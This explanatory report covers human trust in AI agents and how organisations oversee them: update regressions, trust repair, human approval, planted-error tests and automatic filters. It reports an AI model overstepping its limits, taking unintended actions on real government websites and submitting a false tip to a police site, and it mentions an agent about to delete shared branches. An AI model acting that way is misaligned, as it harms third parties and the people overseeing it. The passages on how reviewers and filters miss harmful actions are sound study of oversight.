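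Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied updates to small open models, covering about two years of releases. On one programming test, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125 problems, depending on the model, and the new versions failed 10 to 17 of those. One model that had named the blue whale as the loudest animal chose the howler monkey after its update. These models are much weaker than the ones inside current agents, so the rates may not carry over. More importantly for users, Sheng and Lu found no single warning sign that predicted the new failures across all tasks and updates. Low confidence in the new model's answers was the best predictor for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while measures that compared the two versions helped more often with harder mathematics and code. The new failures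 were also not simply the problems that had been hard for the old version.

An office that tests an update on its own invoices has to allow for chance. If an agent has a 10% chance of failing on any invoice, running the same version again will fail on about 10% of the invoices it got right the first time. Sheng and Lu avoided this variation by making each model always choose its most likely next word. An office can instead run the old version twice, count the invoices that go from right to wrong, and see whether switching to the new version produces more. It can then tell clerks which kinds of invoice the new version handles worse, which would help them more than hearing that average accuracy has risen.

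### Recovery after a single failure

Trust can return within minutes if a failure does no harm. In two driving-simulator experiments, with 31 and 47 participants, people played a game on a tablet while an automated car drove them along a motorway. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each overtaking manoeuvre. In some groups the car malfunctioned partway through the drive, gave a warning and stopped safely at the side of the road.

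| Group | Trust before the malfunction | Just after it | After the next manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, malfunction | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| First experiment, no malfunction (same points in the drive) | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 |
| Second experiment, malfunction with little advance information | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Second experiment, malfunction explained beforehand | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

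By the end of the drive, people who had seen a malfunction trusted the car about as much as those who hadn't. Someone who simply counted failures would have regained trust much more slowly, needing about as many new successes as they had already seen. Participants may instead have been learning that the car fails safely. Trust depends on possible harm as well as on the failure rate, so a safe failure can reassure people. An invoice agent that stops and returns an invoice it can't read reassures a clerk in a similar way, but one that pays the wrong supplier doesn't.

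In the second experiment, some participants learned beforehand that large reflective surfaces could confuse the car's sensors, and experienced a safe stop during practice. Their trust didn't fall significantly when the car malfunctioned, and there was no sign that the warning had lowered it at the start. Because these participants received both the explanation and the practice, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. With only 11 to 13 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest drop in trust.

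Ordinary requests to take over the steering had a less clear effect on trust. In the first experiment, trust dipped after the first request and then recovered. It was still falling after a second request near the end of the drive, which finished too soon to show whether trust would have recovered again. An agent that keeps handing work back may lose people's trust even though asking for help is the right thing for it to do.

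### When failures repeat

Repeated failures are harder to recover from. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes experiments in which Esterwood and Robert tested what a robot can say to restore trust when it makes several mistakes in a row. It reports that apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well, and denials worked worst. After three failures, none of the four fully restored people's view of the robot's ability or integrity. In an earlier experiment on repeated failures, what the robot said affected trust significantly only after the second failure.

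*When Robots Say No* (2025) objects that the robot in Esterwood and Robert's study kept failing, which may have left no time for trust to recover. It is also unclear whether trust should have recovered, because someone who watches a robot fail three times has good evidence that it is less able than they first thought. If an apology had fully restored their trust, the researchers would have counted it as a complete repair, even though the person would have been ignoring that evidence.

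Apologies, explanations and promises also seem to become less effective as failures accumulate, according to a review of research on robots in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026). Breaking a promise lowers trust more than failing again after a simpler response. In one experiment cited in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a robot that promised to do better and then failed lost more trust than one that had said nothing. A supplier would do better not to promise that a fault won't happen again unless it is sure it has found the cause.

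### Apology, explanation and fix

The experiments with robots don't agree on which response restores the most trust. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* cites evidence that detailed explanations restore trust better than vague ones, and that adding an apology helps further. *WSM-Aware HRI* favours apologies in which the robot accepts the blame. But in a navigation experiment described in *When Robots Say No*, an explanation blaming outside circumstances restored the most trust, and one blaming the robot's integrity restored the least. The type of failure may explain some of the disagreement, since an apology seems to help when people attribute a mistake to a lack of skill.

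All these results measure how much trust returns, not whether the agent deserves it. An explanation that attributes a failure to outside circumstances is useful if it is true, because people can then expect the agent to work normally elsewhere. A false one leads people to trust an agent that will fail again. A supplier that chose its explanations only by how much trust they restored could end up blaming the customer's data even when the agent was at fault.

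Unlike an apology, a fix changes the agent. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* describes research in which people trusted a robot more when it tried to put its mistake right, even imperfectly, than when it did nothing. Ding and colleagues found more mixed results. When the chatbot corrected an answer, the user's trust score rose on five of nine occasions and fell on three. When it only added an explanation, without changing whether the answer was right, the score rose on seven of ten. These numbers are very small, and the researchers chose when to intervene, often after trust had already fallen. Still, a correction could plausibly lower trust because it may reveal a mistake the user had missed, in which case the lower trust is probably more accurate.

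| Response | What it changes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | How people feel about the agent or its supplier | Trust returns although the agent is no better |
| Explanation | What people know about when the agent fails | A false explanation leads them to trust it in the wrong cases |
| Promise | What people expect next | Another failure costs more trust than silence would have |
| Fix | How often the agent fails | People don't notice the improvement, or notice a fault they had missed |

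Suppose a faulty update cuts an invoice agent's accuracy from 90% to 80%, and a clerk's trust falls to 80% too. If the supplier apologises without fixing the fault and the clerk's trust rises to 88%, the clerk overtrusts the agent by 8 points. If the supplier fixes the fault without telling the clerk, the agent's accuracy returns to 90% but the clerk's trust stays at 80%, so the clerk undertrusts it by 10 points. If the clerk has also stopped using the agent, nothing will correct that opinion. The supplier therefore needs to fix the agent and show the clerk that it is fixed.

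Waiting for a new clean record is a slow way to show that a fix worked. Suppose the fault affected one in five invoices from foreign suppliers, who send 5% of the office's invoices. If the fault is still there, the agent has about a 4% chance (0.8¹⁴) of getting 14 of these invoices right in a row. The office could run 14 of them through the agent in an afternoon. Waiting for 14 to arrive normally would take about 280 invoices of all kinds, most of which the agent would have got right even without the fix.

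### Whether one failure spreads

A failure can also change trust in systems that had nothing to do with it. Lopez et al. (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, distinguish two reactions to a failure of a car's adaptive cruise control. Drivers with component-specific trust lose trust only in the cruise control, while those with system-wide trust also lose trust in the car's other automated functions.

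In *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009), Keller and Rice tested whether people judge each automated aid separately or trust the system as a whole. Participants flew a simulated unmanned aircraft and watched two gauges for faults, each with its own automated aid. The aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, depending on the condition. Rice, Winter and colleagues report in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (2016) that an unreliable aid reduced trust in the other aid even when that one was reliable. The sample was small and came from one university, and the unreliable aid made up half the system because there were only two aids.

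Later experiments answered that last objection. Rice and colleagues describe one with four gauges and another with eight. Only one aid in each was unreliable, but people still trusted the others less. False alarms reduced trust in the other aids more than missed faults did. A false alarm is hard to overlook, but an operator may never learn of a fault that the aid missed.

Rice and colleagues also asked people to imagine failures. In one scenario, the oxygen masks on a flight dropped by mistake. In the other, a rental car's low-fuel light came on with the tank almost full. People who read about a failure had less trust in the failed device and in unrelated ones, such as the autopilot or the brakes. Age, income and experience with automation didn't predict who would react this way, but a general dislike of failing devices did.

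Some of this spread of distrust may be reasonable. A faulty warning light in a rental car may mean that the company neglects its cars, which would be a good reason to check the brakes. The gauge experiments are better evidence of a mistake, because participants could see how each aid performed. They also conflict with the older research on industrial controllers that Lee and See reviewed, where distrust didn't spread in this way. Operators who know a plant well may be better at judging its parts separately than people who are new to a simulation.

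Distrust can also spread from one of an AI agent's tasks to its others, because people tend to judge it by what a human would find easy. A study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) found that people conclude too much when an AI fails at a task that is easy for humans. An agent that gets a simple sum wrong may still be good at finding unusual clauses in contracts, even though the same mistake by a colleague would be a sensible reason to doubt the rest of their accounts. An office that drops the agent over the sum could therefore lose useful work.

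### From one algorithm to another

Distrust can spread from one organisation to another. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments, with 3,724 participants, on how people react to news of a failure in public services. In one, participants read about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly care was cut from 56 hours to 32. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision and others that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make similar mistakes in Kentucky.

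Participants rated the second algorithm 5.32 and the second person 4.84 on a scale from 1 to 7. The gap was about the same for a nationally representative sample reading about social security and for people who worked in technology reading about fraud checks. In a further experiment, knowing more about AI didn't reduce the gap. Participants thought algorithms were much more alike than people were, and this belief statistically accounted for most of the difference.

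The experiments on benefits compared an algorithm's failure with a person's but had no group that rated the second algorithm without first reading about a failure, so some of the gap might reflect what people already thought of algorithms. But when Longoni and colleagues told participants that different contractors had built the states' algorithms and that they had little in common, the gap almost disappeared (4.64 for the algorithm and 4.45 for the person). A general dislike of algorithms wouldn't explain that change.

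The gap also disappeared when participants read that a person would make the final decision in the second state. That reassurance is justified only if the person checks carefully, and Anthropic's testers let through most of the dangerous commands. Participants were also less willing to apply for benefits or consumer protection after reading about an algorithm's failure. People who need help may therefore go without it because unrelated software made a mistake in another state.

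### When generalising is sound

Longoni and colleagues note that government algorithms are unlikely to be alike, because agencies buy them from different contractors or build their own. But two AI agents with different names and suppliers may run on the same underlying model, and a flaw in that model could affect both.

How far one agent's failure should lower trust in a second agent depends on what the two have in common. Suppose an office has an invoice agent and an expenses agent, both of which handle foreign currency. There is a 10% chance that the invoice agent's model has a flaw that makes agents get half of all foreign-currency invoices wrong. Without the flaw, they get 2% wrong. If the invoice agent then gets one wrong, the chance that its model has the flaw rises from 10% to 0.05/0.068, or about 74%, by Bayes' rule.

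| What the office knows about the expenses agent | Chance that it gets its next foreign-currency item wrong |
|---|---|
| It runs on an unrelated model | 6.8%, the same as before |
| It is equally likely to run on the same model or an unrelated one | 22% |
| It runs on the same model | 37% |

Someone who doesn't know which model an agent uses is therefore right to trust it somewhat less after another agent fails. The office can reduce the uncertainty by asking the supplier which model the expenses agent uses, or by testing the agent directly. If it runs on the same model and gets ten foreign-currency items right, the chance that it has the flaw drops below 1%, assuming its mistakes are independent.

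An office has to know why an agent failed before it can tell which other agents to doubt, because agents can share more than a model. If the invoice agent failed because someone gave it an out-of-date list of suppliers, every agent that uses the list is suspect, whatever model it runs on, but agents that use the same model with a different list are not. If it failed because nobody had tested it, the failure is evidence about every agent the same team introduced.

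For the same reason, one agent's good record should raise trust in others on the same model. If the invoice agent has handled foreign currency well for a year, the office should trust another agent on that model somewhat more. An office that loses trust in all its agents when one fails, but gains trust only in the one that does well, will end up trusting them too little.

### How organisations responded to incidents in 2026

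An organisation often has to respond before it knows the cause. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its AI model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, not just those in which something had gone wrong.

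This treated many evaluations as one system, which is sensible if they have similar access and nobody yet knows which others could go wrong. It also restricted what the model could do without requiring anyone to decide how far to trust it in general. An office could similarly stop an agent from making payments but let it keep drafting them. Switching the agent off completely would end the risk, but letting it draft would give the office evidence for deciding when to lift the restriction.

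In one of the incidents, in July, a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...*, both from October 2026, cover the case. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". That criticism concerned the company's conduct, and making the model more accurate wouldn't address it.

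Trust also stays too high while a fault goes undiscovered or undisclosed. If an agent processes 20 invoices a day and its supplier takes two months to discover and disclose a fault, the office will approve about 800 invoices while trusting the agent more than it would if it knew about the fault. Once the office finds out, it has reason to doubt both the agent and the supplier's other reassurances, since there may be more faults it hasn't heard about.

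It is too early to say how much such incidents changed trust elsewhere. The drop in VentureBeat's survey between July and August doesn't show this, because different people answered each time. A company that wants to know how its own staff react could ask them how much they trust several agents, before and after the next widely reported failure. If trust fell only in agents that share the failed agent's model or supplier, their reaction would be reasonable. If it fell equally in all agents, the company could tell staff which ones the failure affects and then ask again.

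## Can human checking keep trust in line with performance?

Some people who work on AI agents want to improve human review by giving reviewers better information and fewer decisions, and by testing whether they pay attention. Others want software to block harmful actions and measure the agent's record, leaving people only a small share of the decisions.

The choice affects trust as well as safety, because people also learn what an agent is like by checking its work. If a filter blocks every bad payment without telling the clerks, the office loses no money, but the clerks may believe the agent never makes mistakes.

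### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

Both camps need to know how well people review now, which is hard to measure. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful. One reviewer rejects 30 actions, including three of the harmful ones. Another also rejects 30, including all 20 harmful ones. Both approve 97% of the actions, but the first reviewer lets 17 harmful actions through and blocks 27 harmless ones.

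The approval log looks the same for a careful reviewer and a careless one. The time spent on each approval might reveal the careless reviewer, but some people open all the information and don't take it in, as a few of the engineering students did in the life-support simulation. To tell the reviewers apart, the office has to know which actions were harmful. It can find out through a later audit or plant errors itself.

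An audit can start with the rejected actions, since there are only 30 per reviewer. It would find three harmful ones among the careless reviewer's rejections and 20 among the careful reviewer's. But a reviewer who rejects 30 actions for good reasons may still have approved 100 harmful ones. Auditing approved actions can reveal these misses, but slowly. A random sample of 100 of the careless reviewer's 970 approvals would have about a 15% chance of containing none of the 17 harmful ones.

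### Planted errors

A planted error is a wrong proposal that the office mixes in with the agent's real ones and blocks if the reviewer approves it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes planting such errors at banks that use AI agents, and calls the practice habituation testing.

If the careless reviewer catches three of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 15%, but with so few tests the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. If the careful reviewer catches all 20, the office can be 95% confident that this reviewer's true catch rate is at least 86%.

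The office can also use the catch rate to estimate the total number of real errors, including those the reviewer missed. If a reviewer who catches 15% of planted errors has found three real ones, there were probably about 3 / 0.15 = 20. This estimate only works if planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If the reviewer catches 60% of the planted errors because they are obvious, the same three finds will lead the office to estimate only five real errors and be falsely reassured.

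Planting errors can also distort trust. Bainbridge (1983) warned in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on factory control rooms and aircraft, that operators stop trusting a computer if someone artificially makes it fail more often. A careful reviewer who mistook 20 planted errors for the agent's own would think it failed on almost 4% of actions, twice the real rate. The office can prevent this by telling reviewers about each test as soon as they respond to it. Reviewers would then know that tests are common and have a reason to keep looking, but there is little evidence on whether that effect lasts for months.

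### Sampling by risk

An office that can't check everything will find more errors by concentrating on the riskiest actions, as with the disputed invoices, but this can distort its estimate of the agent's error rate. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 actions are deletions and payments to new suppliers, and these include ten of the 20 harmful actions. The other ten are scattered among the 900 routine actions. If an auditor who spots every error checks all 100 risky actions and a random 90 routine ones, they will find about 11 harmful actions among the 190 checked.

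Eleven harmful actions in 190 is 5.8%, almost three times the agent's real rate. Since the auditor checked only a tenth of the routine actions, the one harmful action found there represents about ten. Counting it as ten gives 20 harmful actions in 1,000, which matches the real rate of 2%. That estimate is shaky, because finding no harmful routine actions would have halved it and finding two would have raised it to 3%. But without random checks on routine actions, the office would have no information about half of the harmful ones.

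An office could decide which actions are risky by using the scale that Hsu and colleagues propose. It has 12 classes of action, ordered mainly by how hard they are to undo. Reading a file is near the bottom, while moving money, changing access permissions and creating further agents are near the top.

### Explanations and confidence displays

A system can also help reviewers by giving reasons for an action or showing how confident it is. A confidence display can direct people to doubtful cases, but the score usually comes from the same system whose mistakes they are trying to catch. If the agent marks 100 actions as doubtful and these include 12 of the 20 harmful ones, a clerk who concentrates on the marked actions can catch those 12, but the display will make the other eight look safe.

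*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveyed 96 papers on attempts to match people's trust to what a system can do, and found mixed results. In one experiment with two automated vehicles, telling people what the vehicle could and couldn't do reduced accidents with the less capable one, even though it increased trust in both. In another, showing people more of how a model worked made them worse at noticing and correcting its mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to take in.

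Information about a system can also help people judge its reliability without much changing how they use it. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1994 experiment in which information about an expert system helped users judge its reliability but had little effect on whether they took its advice. In a 2008 experiment, by contrast, people who knew the reliability of a combat identification aid relied on it more than people who didn't.

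Most of the papers in the 2023 survey tested only whether people trusted a reliable system more than an unreliable one. Someone who thinks a 90% accurate system is 95% accurate and a 60% accurate one is 85% accurate would pass that test, despite overtrusting the worse system by 25 points. Wischnewski and colleagues also found no field studies among the 96 papers, and few that recruited experts. These experiments therefore give little idea of how a confidence score affects a clerk who has seen one on every invoice for a year.

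### Reviewing plans instead of steps

Reviewers may pay more attention if they make fewer, larger decisions. Hsu and colleagues' controls include having an agent write out its plan before acting, and requiring approval for single actions, in batches or at checkpoints. A reviewer who spends five seconds on each of 1,000 actions needs about 83 minutes. In the same time, the reviewer could spend 100 seconds on each of 50 plans with 20 steps each.

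Claude Code users reject plans much more often than permission prompts, though not necessarily because they have spotted harm. A plan can also look harmless when the actions are not. A plan to "clean up old branches" would have sounded fine to the programmer whose agent was about to delete them from a shared server. Plan review can prevent this only if the plan names the server and software stops the agent from doing anything the plan doesn't include.

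### Reliability profiles in finance

Hsu and colleagues combine several of these measures in one document for each agent, which they call an Agent Reliability Profile. The first author, Mike Hsu, used to run an American banking regulator, and the proposal is a working draft from September 2026. Each profile states that the agent works reliably with a specified degree of independence, in a specified setting, for specified kinds of action and under specified controls. Tests can disprove this claim. A bank can rely on its own documents, run its own tests or have an independent assessor test the agent.

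The proposal has five levels of agent independence, from T0 to T4. At T2, a person approves every action that matters. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is unsure. A bank can't claim T2 just because its software has an approval button. If the logs show that staff approve actions by reflex, the agent counts as T3.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
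|---|---|---|
| Time taken to approve | Approvals too fast for anyone to have read the proposal | A slow reviewer may be answering emails |
| Edit rate | Whether reviewers ever improve a proposal | A very good agent needs few edits |
| Rejection rate | Whether reviewers ever refuse | The careless and careful reviewers above both reject 3% |
| Sampled review quality | Whether approvals were right | Small samples miss rare errors |
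| Habituation tests | The share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Easy tests make reviewers look better than they are |

The first three measures are easy to collect because the software already records them. However, a reviewer who knows that managers are watching can easily fake them by waiting ten seconds and rejecting a few proposals at random, while results on planted errors are harder to fake.

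A profile also expires after a set period, or earlier if something important changes, such as the model or the agent's permissions. An office with a rule like this would have to retest an updated agent before giving it as much freedom as the old version had. The profiles are still a proposal, so there are no results yet on whether banks that use them catch more errors.

### Rules that people write in advance

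People can also make fewer decisions by writing standing rules, so that the agent asks only when the rules don't give an answer. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who had no professional background in software. The participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its task and seven went beyond it, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

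Participants in one group approved or refused every action. In a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. In the third group, participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approved case by case | Model referred some actions | Wrote rules |
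|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unwanted actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including writing rules |

After adjustment, the share of unwanted actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower among people who wrote rules than among people who approved actions case by case. Yan had later added people to the rules group without random assignment. Among the 94 people originally assigned at random, the gap was 25.0 points, but only 16 of them had written rules.

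The rules mostly failed because they left the decision to participants, who chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and usually said yes when the assistant asked. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133. Only ten of the 35 participants chose "never" for private information. That rule would have blocked two of the unwanted actions without getting in the way of the task, but participants couldn't have known this when they wrote it.

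The difference in approval rates, 66.8% against 40.3%, partly reflects who was still being asked. Someone who chose "never" got no more requests in that category, so the people who still got them may have been more lenient. But this can't explain the whole difference. The 35 rule-writers faced 245 unwanted actions and were asked about 199 of them. At the case-by-case group's rate, they would have approved about 99 of the 245. Even if all 99 had been among the 199 they were asked about, they would have approved 50% of those requests, not 67%.

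The experiment doesn't show where the rest of the difference came from. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the danger. All three groups reported similarly high control over the assistant, so an office can't judge its protection by asking staff whether they feel in control. The session took about 11 minutes and nobody's own money or data was at risk, so people might write stricter rules for a real agent, or change them after a bad experience.

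### Three months of oversight work

Reviewers also need a reason to keep trying. For *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The tutors reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students, and each had to give feedback on at least five a week. With 2,493 interactions in total, they had to leave most unread.

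The tutors could manage the workload, but they found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether it made any difference. Their feedback changed the assistant only once, in week nine. They also disagreed about how the assistant should behave, and one noticed that their own judgements in different chats contradicted each other.

In the same week, Faas and colleagues changed the interface in six ways, with mixed success. Tutors liked a filter that let them choose which conversations to review and a page for sharing interesting ones with each other. They also valued comments on their feedback but wanted them more often, and they remained unsure whether their work mattered.

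Keeping reviewers interested can conflict with measuring the agent's performance. If tutors use the filter to pick the most interesting chats, they may read them more carefully, but their findings won't show how often the assistant goes wrong. An office could let reviewers choose some cases and assign the others at random.

Someone in charge of the course had to decide what counted as a mistake, which better software couldn't do. Planted errors and audits also depend on someone deciding this. A wrong bank account number is clearly an error, but reviewers may disagree about whether an agent's email to a supplier was too blunt. The study involved eight people on one course, who had only about three weeks with the new interface. It didn't measure how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught, so it is better evidence of why reviewers lose interest than of how much they miss as a result.

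### Losing the skill to check

Even a motivated reviewer has to know what a correct result looks like. Bainbridge argued that automation causes the people supervising it to lose this knowledge. Once a machine runs the process, people only watch it and take over when it fails. Skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has only been watching may no longer be as skilled. Failures also tend to involve unusual conditions, which require more skill than normal operation.

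An operator who takes over suddenly doesn't know what has been going on. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Bainbridge also cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour when hardly anything happens. Making them write down readings doesn't solve this, because they can do it without noticing what the numbers are.

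The most serious difficulty in the paper is that a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. If the two disagree, the operator has no good way to tell which is right, so Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task."

Parts of this argument apply less to office work. An invoice clerk usually has time to open the documents, and comparing two amounts takes little skill. Deciding whether a disputed invoice is fair takes more, and a clerk who hasn't handled a dispute for two years may have lost that skill. New staff may never have had it. Bainbridge reported concern that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have. Some of the tutors said they learned from the AI assistant's answers. That made the work more rewarding,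 but people who learn a job from an AI system may also learn its mistakes.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. An office could have each clerk process 20 invoices a week without the agent. This would keep the clerks in practice and show how their accuracy compares with the agent's.

### Evidence from colonoscopy

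Medicine has some of the best evidence on whether skills fade. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who used a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The system was on some days and off others, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

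The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the system arrived. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study wasn't randomised, so something else may have changed between the two periods. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists trends over time, the mix of patients and the season as possible explanations. Patients in the later period were slightly younger and more of them were men. The fall persisted after the researchers adjusted for sex and for whether patients were over 60, but there could be other differences they didn't adjust for. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the growths the doctors missed may mostly have been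 less serious ones.

A longer trial in Norway found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
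|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In the adjusted results, the inexperienced doctors did no better after they stopped using the AI than before they started, so they hadn't learned anything lasting from it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a different study of AI-assisted colonoscopy, calls that study's results reassuring.

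The Polish and Norwegian results may conflict less than they seem to. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors in Norway extends to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. A real loss of two to five points would therefore fit both studies, although they measured slightly different things. The Norwegian doctors also stopped using the AI completely, so they may have got back into practice, whereas the Polish doctors alternated between days with and without it.

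In a letter about the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may have moved their attention to other parts of the job. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. Hospitals could do this by scheduling practice without AI and separately auditing results with and without it. In reply to this letter and other critics, Budzyń and colleagues said that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to give a definite answer.

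None of this measured how well doctors check an AI system's work. But these doctors still did every examination themselves, and the AI only pointed things out. An agent that does the whole job leaves people with much less practice, so any loss of skill could be larger.

### The case for automatic checks

If people get bored, tired and out of practice, it seems sensible to give the checking to software. An automatic check can examine the thousandth action as closely as the first. In the test with planted dangerous commands, Anthropic's automatic check blocked far more of the commands than professional testers did.

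Some automatic controls don't depend on judgement. An agent whose login doesn't allow it to delete files can't delete them, however persuasive its reasons, and a payment limit works equally well at any time of the week. Hsu and colleagues argue that an agent working alone within tested limits of this kind may be safer than one that depends on an unreliable person to step in.

Software is also much easier to test than people. An office can run 200 harmful test actions through a filter every night without tiring anyone or damaging anyone's trust. Testing a clerk on 200 planted errors could take months.

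If the office records every action and audits a random sample, it can publish the agent's error rate for each kind of task. Staff could then base their trust on those rates instead of on the few mistakes they happen to notice.

### Checking the check

The main objection to automatic checks is that someone still has to decide how far to trust the check itself. Bainbridge raised this in 1983 by asking who notices when an alarm system stops working. People tend to stop monitoring an alarm that has worked well for a long time, just as they stop monitoring the machine it is attached to.

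Suppose an agent attempts 20 harmful actions in every thousand, and a filter blocks 89% of them. It blocks about 18 and lets two through. An update then cuts the filter's catch rate to 50%, so it blocks ten and lets ten through. The office sees blocked actions fall by almost half, as they would if the agent had improved. Nightly tests with 200 harmful actions would reveal the fault at once, because the filter would catch about 100 instead of 178, but these tests only cover kinds of harm that someone has thought of.

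Yan also built and tested an AI classifier that decides which category of rule applies to each of an agent's tools. When the rule was "never", the classifier missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending low-confidence cases to a person reduced the misses only to 11%, because the classifier was often confident when it was wrong. When it classified ten difficult tools ten times each, its labels for what the tools do varied between runs for five of them. These were deliberately hard cases, so they don't show how often such a classifier would fail in ordinary use.

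A second check helps only if it makes different mistakes than the first. Two filters that each miss 11% of harmful actions would together miss about 1% if their mistakes were unrelated. If both run on the same model and have the same blind spots, they could still miss 11%. A filter that runs on the same model as the agent may also share the agent's blind spots.

Passing doubtful cases to a person brings back the weaknesses of human review. In Yan's second group, the model referred all seven unwanted actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. A check that can refuse an action avoids this weakness, but it will also block some useful work, and someone has to handle the complaints.

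Automatic checks can also make people trust an agent too much. If a filter stops 18 of every 20 harmful actions before clerks see them, even a clerk who notices everything will think the agent is about ten times safer than it is. This matters if the office later gives the agent work that the filter doesn't cover. Showing clerks what the filter has blocked would correct their impression, although they may stop reading the list if it is long and comes every day.

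### What would decide between them

An organisation could settle much of the dispute by randomly assigning similar work to three arrangements for a year. In the first, people would approve the agent's actions. In the second, an automatic check would block some actions, and people would audit a random sample afterwards. The third would use both the check and human approval. Independent auditors would count the harmful actions each arrangement let through, the harmless ones it held up and the hours it took. The organisation would plant the same errors in all three, including some kinds the check's designers hadn't seen.

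The case for human approval depends on what people catch that software misses. In Anthropic's test, testers refused only 5% of the dangerous commands that got past the automatic check. But those testers had no special knowledge of the work, whereas a clerk may know that a supplier closed last month, which no filter could detect from the invoice. Human approval is worth keeping where such errors occur if clerks catch many of them and still do so after a year. If their catch rate falls to a few per cent, the office would do better to put their time into audits.

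The organisation should also ask staff each month to estimate the agent's accuracy, as in the year-long study proposed earlier, because a checking arrangement could let very little harm through and still leave people badly wrong about the agent.

Partway through, the organisation should weaken the automatic check without telling the people who rely on it, keeping a hidden backup to prevent real harm. It should weaken the agent in the same way under the arrangement with human approval. If the staff who run the automatic check notice within days and the human approvers take months, that would favour automatic checks, and the reverse would favour human approval.
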